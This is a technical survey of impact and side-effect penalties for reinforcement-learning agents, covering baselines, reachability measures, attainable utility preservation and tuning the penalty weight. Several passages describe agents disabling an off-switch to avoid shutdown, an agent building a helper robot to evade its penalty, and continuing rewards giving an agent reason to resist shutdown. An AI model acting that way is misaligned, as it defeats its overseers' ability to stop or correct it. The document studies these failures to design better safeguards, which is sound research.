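The penalty compares the result of taking the action and then doing nothing for τ − 1 steps with the result of doing nothing for τ steps from the same point. In the case of the robot and the belt, the vase ends up broken in the first future and whole in the second, so the robot is penalized for the breakage when it sets the vase down. In the off-switch case, the agent is running in one future and shut down in the other.

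The window τ has to be long enough for the damage to appear. Turner and colleagues found that its length did not affect their results as long as it covered the relevant events, which is easy to ensure in a 20-step episode. Naiff and Goel treat how to choose a sufficient window as an open problem, and it seems harder when effects take years to appear.

### Recoverable and irrecoverable pushes

The Box gridworld tests the deviation measure more than the baseline. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal that gives a reward of 50, and every move gives a reward of -1. On the shortest route, which takes five moves, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a seven-move route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. The returns are 45 and 43, so an agent without a penalty puts the box in the corner.

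A natural penalty would charge the agent for making it hard to get back to the baseline state. Write C(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x:

$$C(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. At γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When γᵣ = 1, time doesn't matter and C is just the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is then

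$$d_{\text{UR}}(s; s') = 1 - C(s; s'),$$

which counts how hard it is to return from the actual state s to one particular state, the baseline s′.

Unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 after either push. The agent can move the box back after pushing it right, but it finishes on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original arrangement of box and agent. Since both pushes incur the same penalty, the agent takes the route that is two moves shorter, which puts the box in the corner.

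Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(C(s'; x) - C(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Relative reachability considers every state x, not only the baseline. It averages how much harder each state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counting states that are easier to reach as zero (a truncated difference).

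One of their examples has two vases and a robot that can break either. The world has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Let the baseline be the state with both vases whole, and let γᵣ = 1. From the baseline, the robot can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole or the one with only the second broken. After breaking both, it can reach only the state it is in.

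| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 |

Under unreachability, a robot that has broken one vase can break the other without further penalty. Under relative reachability, breaking the second vase adds another 1/4 to the penalty. In Box, pushing the box into the corner rules out every arrangement in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it to the right rules out far fewer, so the agent has a reason to make the two extra moves. In the 2018 version, the agent made them for every λ between 0.05 and 2. That version summed over the states without dividing by their number, so these values aren't comparable with later ones. The distance penalty failed at every λ because it was the same for both pushes.

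In the Vase gridworld, relative reachability complicates the case against the inaction baseline. With γᵣ = 1, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put it back and so can still reach every state reachable from the baseline. With no penalty, the agent has nothing to offset. That is why, in 2018, undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed all three tests. Krakovna and colleagues warned that discounting might bring offsetting back, and it does. With γᵣ below 1, states with a broken vase are a few steps further from the agent's current state than from the baseline state, so the agent receives a small penalty on every step until it puts the vase back. In practice, designers need discounting if they want the penalty to cover reversible damage, such as a mess that would take someone an hour to clear up.

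### The revised experiment

The 2019 version combined each of the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with several deviation measures. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action and corrects the entry after each try. Krakovna and colleagues trained each combination from 20 random seeds and searched for the best λ between 0.1 and 300. They judged the results by a score that is hidden from the agent and represents what the designer really wants, rescaled so that 0 stands for the unsafe behaviour and 1 for the best possible behaviour. They also added a goal for the agent to reach in Sushi, because the lack of any reward in the earlier version had caused trouble with convergence.

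With discounted relative reachability, the agents behaved as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Pushes the box where it can recover it |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Pushes the box where it can recover it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Pushes the box where it can recover it |

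Attainable utility, a measure of how well the agent could pursue other goals, followed the same pattern. With unreachability, the agent put the box in the corner under all the baselines. It left the sushi alone under the starting-state baseline, but only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable from the outset. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the agent does about the sushi, and can't influence that choice. This shows that a crude deviation measure can hide a baseline's flaw.

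The agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, so Box is the only gridworld that tests whether the penalty prevents harm. In Vase, the task reward alone produces nearly ideal behaviour. In Sushi, an unpenalised agent has no particular reason to touch the dish, though apparently it sometimes does. Interference and offsetting in these two gridworlds are harms that the penalty introduces, and a designer who used the wrong baseline there would have done better with no penalty.

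### The off-switch

A further test concerns truncated and absolute differences. Turner and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent shuts down after two steps, before it can reach its goal, unless it first disables an off-switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of this with the starting-state and inaction baselines. In the inaction baseline, the agent has shut down and can reach nothing further, whereas an agent that disables the switch can reach far more. A truncated difference doesn't penalize this gain, and the agent disabled the switch. It left the switch alone when the penalty used an absolute difference, which counts gains as well as losses.

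The stepwise baseline doesn't fix this. In tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent with a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts still disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but it accepted shutdown when the penalty used an absolute difference. The two groups got different results for the starting-state baseline. With that baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch unless λ exceeded 1.

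Absolute differences also penalize improvements. In Vase with the inaction baseline, more states are reachable if the vase is rescued than if it breaks, and an absolute difference counts this as deviation. Offsetting then returns even without discounting. An absolute difference with a stepwise baseline did best, since it penalizes an improvement only once and gives the agent no reason to reverse it. Turner and colleagues' main agent used this combination, with attainable utility as the measure, and passed all five of their tests. However, penalizing improvements may discourage beneficial changes too strongly.

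### Weighing the results

The evidence is stronger for the failures than for the successes. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ for each combination by looking at the hidden score, which a real designer does not have, since a designer who could write down that score could use it as the reward. A success shows that some λ between 0.1 and 300 gives good behaviour, but it is little evidence that a designer would find that value. A failure means that even the best λ in that range didn't help, which suggests that the problem is in the baseline or the deviation measure and that tuning λ won't fix it.

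Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged the problem and thought it would be useful to set λ automatically, just below the level at which the agent gives up its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and derives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Choosing λ then involves less guesswork, but someone or something still has to recognise an undesirable outcome.

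The agents also had a perfect simulator to compute their baselines. The simulator matters less for the starting state, which an agent only has to remember. The inaction baseline requires simulating everything that would have happened since the agent began, and errors would presumably grow with time. A one-step comparison needs much less simulation, but rollouts add some back. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that learned its penalty from experience, without a simulator or rollouts, and it passed every test except the off-switch, where the damage is delayed.

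Relative reachability also scales poorly because it compares every pair of states. A ten-by-ten grid with one agent and one box has about 10,000 states, and so about 100 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues said that the exact formula is not practical beyond gridworlds and suggested using a sample of representative states.

Turner and colleagues' tests support the main findings. With attainable utility as the measure, their starting-state agent stopped a pallet moving towards a person waiting for it, and their inaction agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. The two studies aren't fully independent, since the belt came from Krakovna and colleagues, who also commented on Turner and colleagues' paper. But interference and offsetting follow from the arithmetic of the baselines, so they would very likely appear in other settings where the penalty works as intended. These experiments, now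 seven or eight years old, can't show whether a stepwise baseline would work as well outside such small worlds.

### The person in the vat

A more recent gridworld study, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), shows what the stepwise baseline leaves out. Its setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats in its way, and in some worlds a person is trapped in one of them. The task reward has no term for the vats or the person.

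They chose the stepwise baseline for the reasons already given. Their penalty counts only losses, measured by how much an action lowers the reward the agent can expect under a set of randomly generated reward functions. For four of their six worlds, the table gives the percentages of vats left intact and people rescued over the last 100 training episodes.

| World | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With penalty and empathy term |
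|---|---|---|---|
| Vat in the way, nobody inside | 4 intact | 99.5 intact | 99 intact |
| Vat in the way, person inside | 1 intact, 99 rescued | 99.7 intact, 0.3 rescued | 0.2 intact, 99.8 rescued |
| Person in a vat off the route | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 0.2 intact, 99.8 rescued |
| Several vats, rescue needs a detour | 97 intact, 4 rescued | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 52 intact, 99.7 rescued |

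The penalty worked as designed in the first row. In the second row, the unpenalised agent had been rescuing the person by accident, because the vat was on its shortest route, and the penalty stopped both the breakage and the rescues. The person stays in the vat if the agent does nothing, so the neutral state includes a trapped person. The agent is therefore penalised for breaking the vat but not for leaving someone inside it.

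Tong and colleagues solved this with a second term, which they call empathy. An agent that steps into a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, so it learns from its own experience that being in a vat is bad. The empathy term applies those learned values to the other person's position and rewards actions that improve it compared with a no-op. This keeps the stepwise baseline but changes the deviation measure, which now counts gains as well as losses for the other person, so a rescue scores above neutral.

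Both the empathy term and the side-effect penalty are necessary. With the empathy term alone, the agent smashed nearly every vat in the world where nobody needed rescuing. The weights also matter, since at the lowest setting tested, the agent again smashed empty vats to save a few steps. Tong and colleagues designed the worlds along with the method, and the grids are only seven squares by five, so the high rescue rates are weak evidence about harder settings. The near-zero rescue rates under the penalty alone are more informative, because they follow from treating inaction as neutral when someone is already in danger.

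## Setting the size of the penalty: attainable utility preservation

If λ is too small, the agent smashes empty vats, and if it is too large, the agent never cooks the omelette. To choose a value in between, a designer has to know the unit of deviation that λ multiplies, because λ = 2 may give a trivial penalty in one unit and a prohibitive one in another. Attainable utility preservation, the method for which Turner and colleagues devised the stepwise inaction baseline, addresses this by expressing deviation as a fraction. It penalizes an action according to how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with a no-op.

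The penalty is based on other goals because designers rarely get a reward function right the first time. They watch the agent and correct the reward when they notice a mistake, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected reward would need. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place can drive back, but if it breaks an expensive machine, correcting its reward won't repair the machine. Nobody can write down the correct reward in advance, but serious damage tends to hinder many goals at once, as spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one, even if the range doesn't include it.

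### The penalty and its scale

The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, one for each of the other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent could earn under the i-th of them if it took action a in state s and pursued only that goal afterwards. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

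The scaling term is the total that the agent could attain after a no-op,

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

and the full reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

Suppose the vase robot has three auxiliary goals, and after a no-op it could attain values of 10, 8 and 2 on them. The second goal requires an unbroken vase.

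| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Detour | 9.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.9 |

Breaking the vase is worth 1 − 0.25λ and the detour 0.9 − 0.025λ. The detour becomes better once 0.225λ exceeds 0.1, at λ ≈ 0.44. Doing nothing is worth 0 and becomes better than the detour once 0.025λ exceeds 0.9, at λ = 36. The robot therefore breaks the vase when λ is below 0.44, walks around it when λ is between 0.44 and 36, and does nothing when λ is above 36.

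The scaling term matters because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by 100, as if converting it from euros to cents, leaves its best policy unchanged but multiplies every Q-value by 100. Without scaling, the robot would take the detour for λ between about 0.022 and 1.8 in euros, and between 0.00022 and 0.018 in cents. At λ = 1, it would therefore take the detour if the rewards were in euros but stay still if they were in cents. With scaling, the factor of 100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

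A constant added to the auxiliary rewards doesn't cancel in the same way. If it raises every Q-value in the table by 10, the penalties stay at 5 and 0.5, but the scale grows from 20 to 50, and the useful range of λ becomes 1.1 to 90. Turner and colleagues describe dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead. Added constants then drop out, because a penalty contains only differences, and λ becomes the amount subtracted from the reward for taking that mild action. Neither version corrects for different units among the auxiliary rewards. If only the second goal's reward were measured in cents, it would contribute 800 of the 812 points in the scale, and changes to the other goals would hardly affect the penalty.

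The units of the task reward matter too, but a designer who doubles that reward can keep the same best policy by doubling λ.

### When no λ works

The calculation for the vase has a general form. Let a harmful action earn task reward r_h at a scaled penalty of p_h, and let a safe action earn the smaller reward r_s at the smaller penalty p_s. The agent chooses the safe action when

$$\frac{r_h - r_s}{p_h - p_s} < \lambda < \frac{r_s}{p_s}.$$

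A useful λ thus lies in a window, which exists only if r_s/p_s is greater than r_h/p_h, meaning that the safe action earns more task reward per unit of penalty than the harmful one. The window is so wide here because the detour earns 36 per unit and breaking the vase earns 4. If the detour disturbed the other goals more, with a scaled penalty of 0.2, the window would shrink to between 2 and 4.5. At 0.23 there would be no window, and as λ rose the robot would switch directly from breaking the vase to standing still.

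Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the deviation measure ranks the actions in the wrong order. An AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a reward for output and a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases. One reaction produces a small amount of waste that is mostly toxic, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. At a high λ the plant shuts down, and at a lower λ the system may choose the toxic reaction because its penalty is smaller. Tuning λ can't fix this, since the penalty doesn't depend on toxicity.

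### Random goals in small gridworlds

The agent that passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests had auxiliary goals that each assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. None was designed to be about vases, crates or people. Turner and colleagues used 30 such goals by default, but five were enough for good behaviour in the gridworld where an agent can wedge a crate in a corner. They argue that if the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The agent's success with only five suggests that wedging the crate lowers what it can attain under most goals.

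They also varied λ. When it was small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task, whatever random goals it had. The upper limit is 1 because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary return to 0. The penalty then equals the scale, so the fraction is exactly 1. The reward for the task is 1 point, so finishing is worth 1 − λ. (For the vase robot, λ could be as high as 36 only because its other goals remained attainable after the detour.) A designer can work out the limit of 1 before training, which is a practical advantage of the scaling term. The default λ of 0.67 is below this limit.

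The discount factor also affects the penalty. At low values of γ, an auxiliary return depends mostly on the squares next to the agent, so every ordinary step changes it a lot and moving incurs a large penalty. In the crate gridworld, the agent performed best at about γ = 0.996. With γ closer to 1, it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values and performed worse.

### SafeLife

Those gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test and wrote that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid creating and destroying cells. It can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching, because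 cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and one rewarded it for removing red cells. Each world also contained green cells, which did not affect the task reward, so any damage to them was a side effect. The researchers measured that damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 meant no disturbance, and each disturbed pattern typically added about 4.

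SafeLife has billions of states, too many for a table of random numbers, so the single auxiliary goal came from a neural network instead. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. The network was then trained to compress each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task with the penalty, while the penalty weight λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. This gradual rise let the agent learn the task before the penalty became heavy. If λ had been large too early, the agent would have avoided the penalty by doing nothing.

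The table compares the result with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Grey cells, with random spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

Another agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value, which amounts to a starting-state baseline. It earned less task reward than the attainable-utility agent in all four tasks. In the three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted, it protected the green cells well, and in two of them it did so better than the attainable-utility agent. In the fourth, where spawners kept adding yellow cells at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, as one would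 expect when the penalty counts changes the agent didn't make.

Again, λ worked only within a limited range. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving. These values aren't comparable with the gridworld values because the SafeLife formula has no scaling term.

Turner and colleagues adjusted their settings on the first task only and then reused them on the other three. That makes the SafeLife result better evidence than a search for the best λ in each world, since a designer could have done the same. The size of the effect is less certain. They tested the agents in their training worlds, typically eight per set, and performance depended on which worlds the generator produced. In another batch of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. Using four or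 eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers after the gridworld results, so the explanation of why random goals help seems incomplete. The experiments are six years old and used small networks that learned a single game.

### Lowering λ step by step

In the gridworld study, Turner and colleagues proposed starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The vase robot, for example, stands still when λ is above 36. Below that it takes the detour, and λ would have to fall much further before the robot broke anything. The designer only has to watch for the agent to complete the task, without needing the hidden score that the earlier gridworld experiments used for tuning.

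Lindner and colleagues object that steps of a fixed size may jump over the window. A designer who starts λ at 90 and subtracts 45 each time sees a motionless robot at 90 and 45, and a broken vase at 0. Repeatedly halving λ is safer because it can't miss a window whose upper edge is more than twice its lower edge, and for the vase the upper edge is 81 times the lower. But a designer doesn't know this ratio in advance, and Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the useful range may be very small and hard to find safely. If there is no window, the first useful-looking behaviour to appear as λ falls will be harmful.

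Another difficulty is that each situation has its own window. A fixed λ has to lie inside all of them, including those for situations that never came up in testing.

### Adjusting λ after each loss

A system can instead keep correcting λ while it operates. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule for this. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a broken vase and 0 for a whole one. The designer sets a target ε for the average loss and a step size η. The update is

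$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \varepsilon).$$

(Their own formula has the opposite sign, because a larger λ makes their system bolder.)

Suppose the vase robot repeats its task with a fresh vase each time, starting at λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and a target of 0.05. Each broken vase raises λ by 0.095, and each intact one lowers it by 0.005. The robot breaks five vases, which brings λ to 0.475, just inside the window. It then takes the detour seven times, which lowers λ to 0.44, so it breaks another vase. From then on it breaks one vase in every twenty runs, which is the target rate.

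The reason the average comes out right is that the updates add up. After T decisions,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If λ has an upper bound, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average loss ends up at or below the target. This holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary picks.

The ceiling depends on a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call being eventually safe. There must be some level of caution, λ_safe, and some number of steps, K, such that whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. K can exceed 1 because a moving robot may need a few moments to get out of the way. If λ starts no more than one step size above λ_safe, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

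$$\frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + K}{T}.$$

They tested the rule on a simulated robot that crosses a busy plaza among pedestrians from a video recording. λ weighted the distance to people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds and collided with someone. A robot with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived. With the adjusting rule, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three step sizes, but at a smaller one λ changed too slowly and the robot hit someone. Even in the successful runs, the robot came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a pedestrian, because the target applies to the average distance. The test used one scene, so the times are weak evidence about other places.

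Every safe run lowers λ, so in the vase example the rule holds λ near the lower edge of the window, where harm occurs as often as the designer has said is acceptable. This suits frequent, minor harms such as failed grasps on an assembly line, another test case. It seems a poor fit for a harm that must never happen. The rule also doesn't guarantee how much of the task gets done. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines the rule with a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, for use with language-model agents.

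When the penalty is measured against a no-op, a very large λ leaves the agent only the actions that carry no penalty, including doing nothing. The condition therefore holds only if all of these actions are harmless. Doing nothing can cause harm. In the pedestrian simulation, people sometimes walked into the robot when a competing method made it stop. The condition also fails if some other harmful action has a measured penalty of zero, because no λ is then large enough to prevent it.

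### Helper agents

Stuart Armstrong looked for such actions in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, an agent in a gridworld earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on a single auxiliary goal, getting any robot to a red button. That goal is worth γ⁸ from eight steps away. The agent can also assemble a helper robot from parts beside it.

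Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent builds the helper without legs and programs it to stand still for two turns and then pursue the agent's goal. At each stage, the agent's quickest way to press the red button is still to walk there, and the helper can't get in the way because it stands still for two turns. The agent's attainable utility hasn't changed, so building the helper incurs no penalty. From then on the agent chooses only the no-op, so its penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

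The plain inaction baseline restrains the helper somewhat more. Suppose the penalty applies only when the agent becomes better able to press the red button than it was at the start. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes close to the red one, so avoiding all penalty requires a winding route of 28 turns. At γ = 0.9, arriving after 9 turns is worth 0.39 and arriving after 28 is worth 0.05. A helper can take the direct route without penalty, because the formula measures the agent's distance from the red button and the agent hasn't moved. The agent therefore does better by building a helper than by taking the winding route if building takes fewer than 19 turns.

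This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper, because if it could order the helper onto the red button, the helper's position would count towards its own attainable utility. The agent also has to avoid pressing the red button itself. The restriction on what the agent is able to do has therefore become a weaker restriction on what it actually does. Armstrong points out that the agent doesn't need a helper, since it could get the same result by limiting its own future actions. For example, if it locked its steering so that it couldn't turn towards the red button, it could walk straight past.

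One remedy is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but then the formula has to identify helpers. A boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button could serve the same purpose, and it makes little sense to measure what a boulder could attain. Another proposal adds an auxiliary goal that rewards any state except the one just before the helper exists. Inaction rollouts would then differ depending on whether the agent builds the helper, and the agent would be penalized for the difference. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replies that penalizing the agent for building the helper isn't enough, because the penalty would have to exceed those the agent would incur by doing the work itself, and the helper, once built, can control the auxiliary returns very precisely.

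He constructed his example by hand, with one auxiliary goal and a convenient pile of parts. With many goals, a helper would have to hold many quantities steady at once, which he accepts is harder. The agents in the gridworld and SafeLife experiments had no way to build such a helper, so their results aren't evidence for or against the objection. The objection applies to agents capable enough to plan around the formula, and it seems strong for them, because raising λ only increases the incentive to find an action with no penalty.

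### Doubts about impact penalties in general

Other researchers doubt that penalties on impact, however well designed, will do much to make AI systems act as people intend. Turner collected their reasons in a discussion titled *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Rohin Shah, quoted there from his newsletter, argues that a penalty can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the system able to do useful work all at once. He thought research had concentrated on the first two aims and would eventually have to address how they limit the system's usefulness.

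Nearly everything that differs between two states of a gridworld is something a person might care about, but most of what differs between two states of a real room is the position of air molecules. An auxiliary goal drawn at random for the room would mostly reward particular arrangements of air. An agent that can't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. One contributor concludes that designers should choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people value, and expects this to be easier than specifying human values completely. Another suspects that choosing such goals would take about as much human input as teaching the system human values directly, and a system taught those values wouldn't need the penalty.

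People disagree partly about what the penalty is for. If it prevents only catastrophes, a system that relies on it may still cause many smaller harms, and one contributor infers that nobody could safely use such a system for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* answers such criticisms by noting that critics sometimes fault impact penalties for failing at something they were never meant to do. That reply is fair if the penalty is one safeguard among several, but it doesn't help a designer whose agent has no other protection against smaller harms.

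The contributor who raised the problem of air molecules thought the most informative next step was to try impact penalties beyond gridworlds, for instance in Atari games. The test in SafeLife was such a step, and it showed that the method can work in a world with billions of states. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle irrelevant detail, because a SafeLife screen shows little besides the game's cells, walls and crates.

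## When doing nothing causes harm: the moving car and the open door

Standing still never caused damage in the gridworlds, but an agent driving a car at speed has no such harmless action. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means letting go of the wheel and crashing. If the baseline is the outcome of doing nothing, a crash is neutral. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

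### Letting go of the wheel

Suppose the agent brakes sharply in a bend and the coffee spills over the seats. The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts compares a future in which the agent brakes and then does nothing more with one in which it does nothing from the bend onwards. The car leaves the road in both futures, so both have coffee on the seats when they are compared at the end of the window.

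Dropping the rollouts would not help much. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, missing one step hardly matters, and the penalty would register the coffee. But it would miss any damage that takes longer than that to appear, which rollouts were added to catch. Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent considers a jump, the simulation doesn't let it prepare for the landing, so a harmless jump may look like a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead of a string of no-ops.

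The plain inaction baseline works better if the trip starts in a garage. If the agent had done nothing since then, the car would still be parked there with clean seats, so the spilled coffee counts as a deviation. This no longer holds if the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, because the car is already moving in the starting state. The stepwise baseline has the same problem at every step of every trip, since it always starts from the car's current state.

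The difficulty affects any continuous control task, meaning one where a system has to keep acting to keep things safe. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there. The problem is hard partly because "doing nothing" has no single meaning outside a simulator. In a gridworld, the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a car, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel, holding it in place, or never having left the garage.

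### Opening a door and closing it again

Doing nothing can also be harmful because of something the agent did earlier. In their 2020 work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a store. It must open the door to get out, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes a little time.

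In this example, a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation and nothing else counts. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty of λ as soon as it opens the door, because opening it and then doing nothing breaks the vase, while doing nothing at all does not. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent walks away, but it would also break if the agent stood still, so there is no further penalty. If the agent closes the door, it saves a vase that a no-op would have broken. A truncated difference ignores this improvement, and an absolute difference penalises it.

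| Baseline | Penalty if the door stays open | Penalty if the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, truncated difference | λ | λ |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute difference | λ | 2λ |
| Inaction | λ for every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, before the vase breaks, and doesn't remove the penalty if the agent saves the vase. Since closing the door takes time, the agent leaves it open. The inaction baseline compares the house with one where the agent never opened the door, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing it.

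Krakovna has also described a version with a car on a straight road. The agent accelerates, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing in front of a red light. The agent was penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated, and braking does not cancel that penalty.

These examples changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline, which had done best in her own gridworlds. In an interview with Filan (2021) on AXRP, she said that she had once considered it clearly better because it prevents offsetting, but now thought it the wrong choice because some offsetting is good. For Krakovna and colleagues, whether the agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo its effects. In the vase-belt gridworld, the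 task is to keep the vase off the belt, so the agent should not put it back.

Neither baseline can make this distinction, because the stepwise baseline discourages all offsetting and the inaction baseline encourages all of it. Suppose the agent closes the door and brings home some milk. The milk would not be in the house if the agent had done nothing, so once the agent has collected its reward, it has a reason to take the milk back to the store.

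### Protecting the finished task

Krakovna and colleagues recommend keeping the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the task's outcome. In the vase-belt gridworld, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for rescuing it.

In the earlier twenty-step calculation, the agent received a single reward for the rescue and did better by putting the vase back for every positive λ. Suppose instead that it earns 1 for each step the vase is whole. Over the 15 steps after the vase would have broken, keeping it safe is worth 15(1 − λ), and putting it back so that it breaks two steps late is worth 2(1 − λ). The agent therefore keeps the vase safe whenever λ is below 1.

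Krakovna told Filan that the original reward was badly designed anyway. In her first version of the gridworld, the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again to collect the reward repeatedly. She stopped this by making sure the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She thinks the task reward should specify what to do and the penalty what not to do, so the task reward should be designed to prevent bad offsetting. She acknowledged that this means more work for whoever writes the task reward.

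Filan doubted that anyone could do this work for an ambitious task. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do countless things that deviate from a world where the system did nothing. The task reward would have to protect these consequences. But if the system builds a nuclear power station that pollutes its surroundings, the reward should not protect the pollution, because the system ought to clean it up. Krakovna had no good answer, but she mentioned resetting the baseline once the task is complete. This would remove the reason to return the milk, though she called the idea "a bit hacky". Any damage still to come at the reset would also become part of the new baseline, unless the designer added a rollout there.

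Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the repair:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it accept new harm. At λ = 0.5 in the example above, a whole vase earns 1 per step and costs 0.5, so the agent would tolerate up to one further unit of damage per step to keep it whole.
- Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the reward accumulates along the way.
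- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being shut down.

The last objection seems the hardest to answer, since the continuing reward also stops the agent from putting the vase back. This is the same problem as survival bias in imitation learning, and making the rewards negative would only replace it with termination bias.

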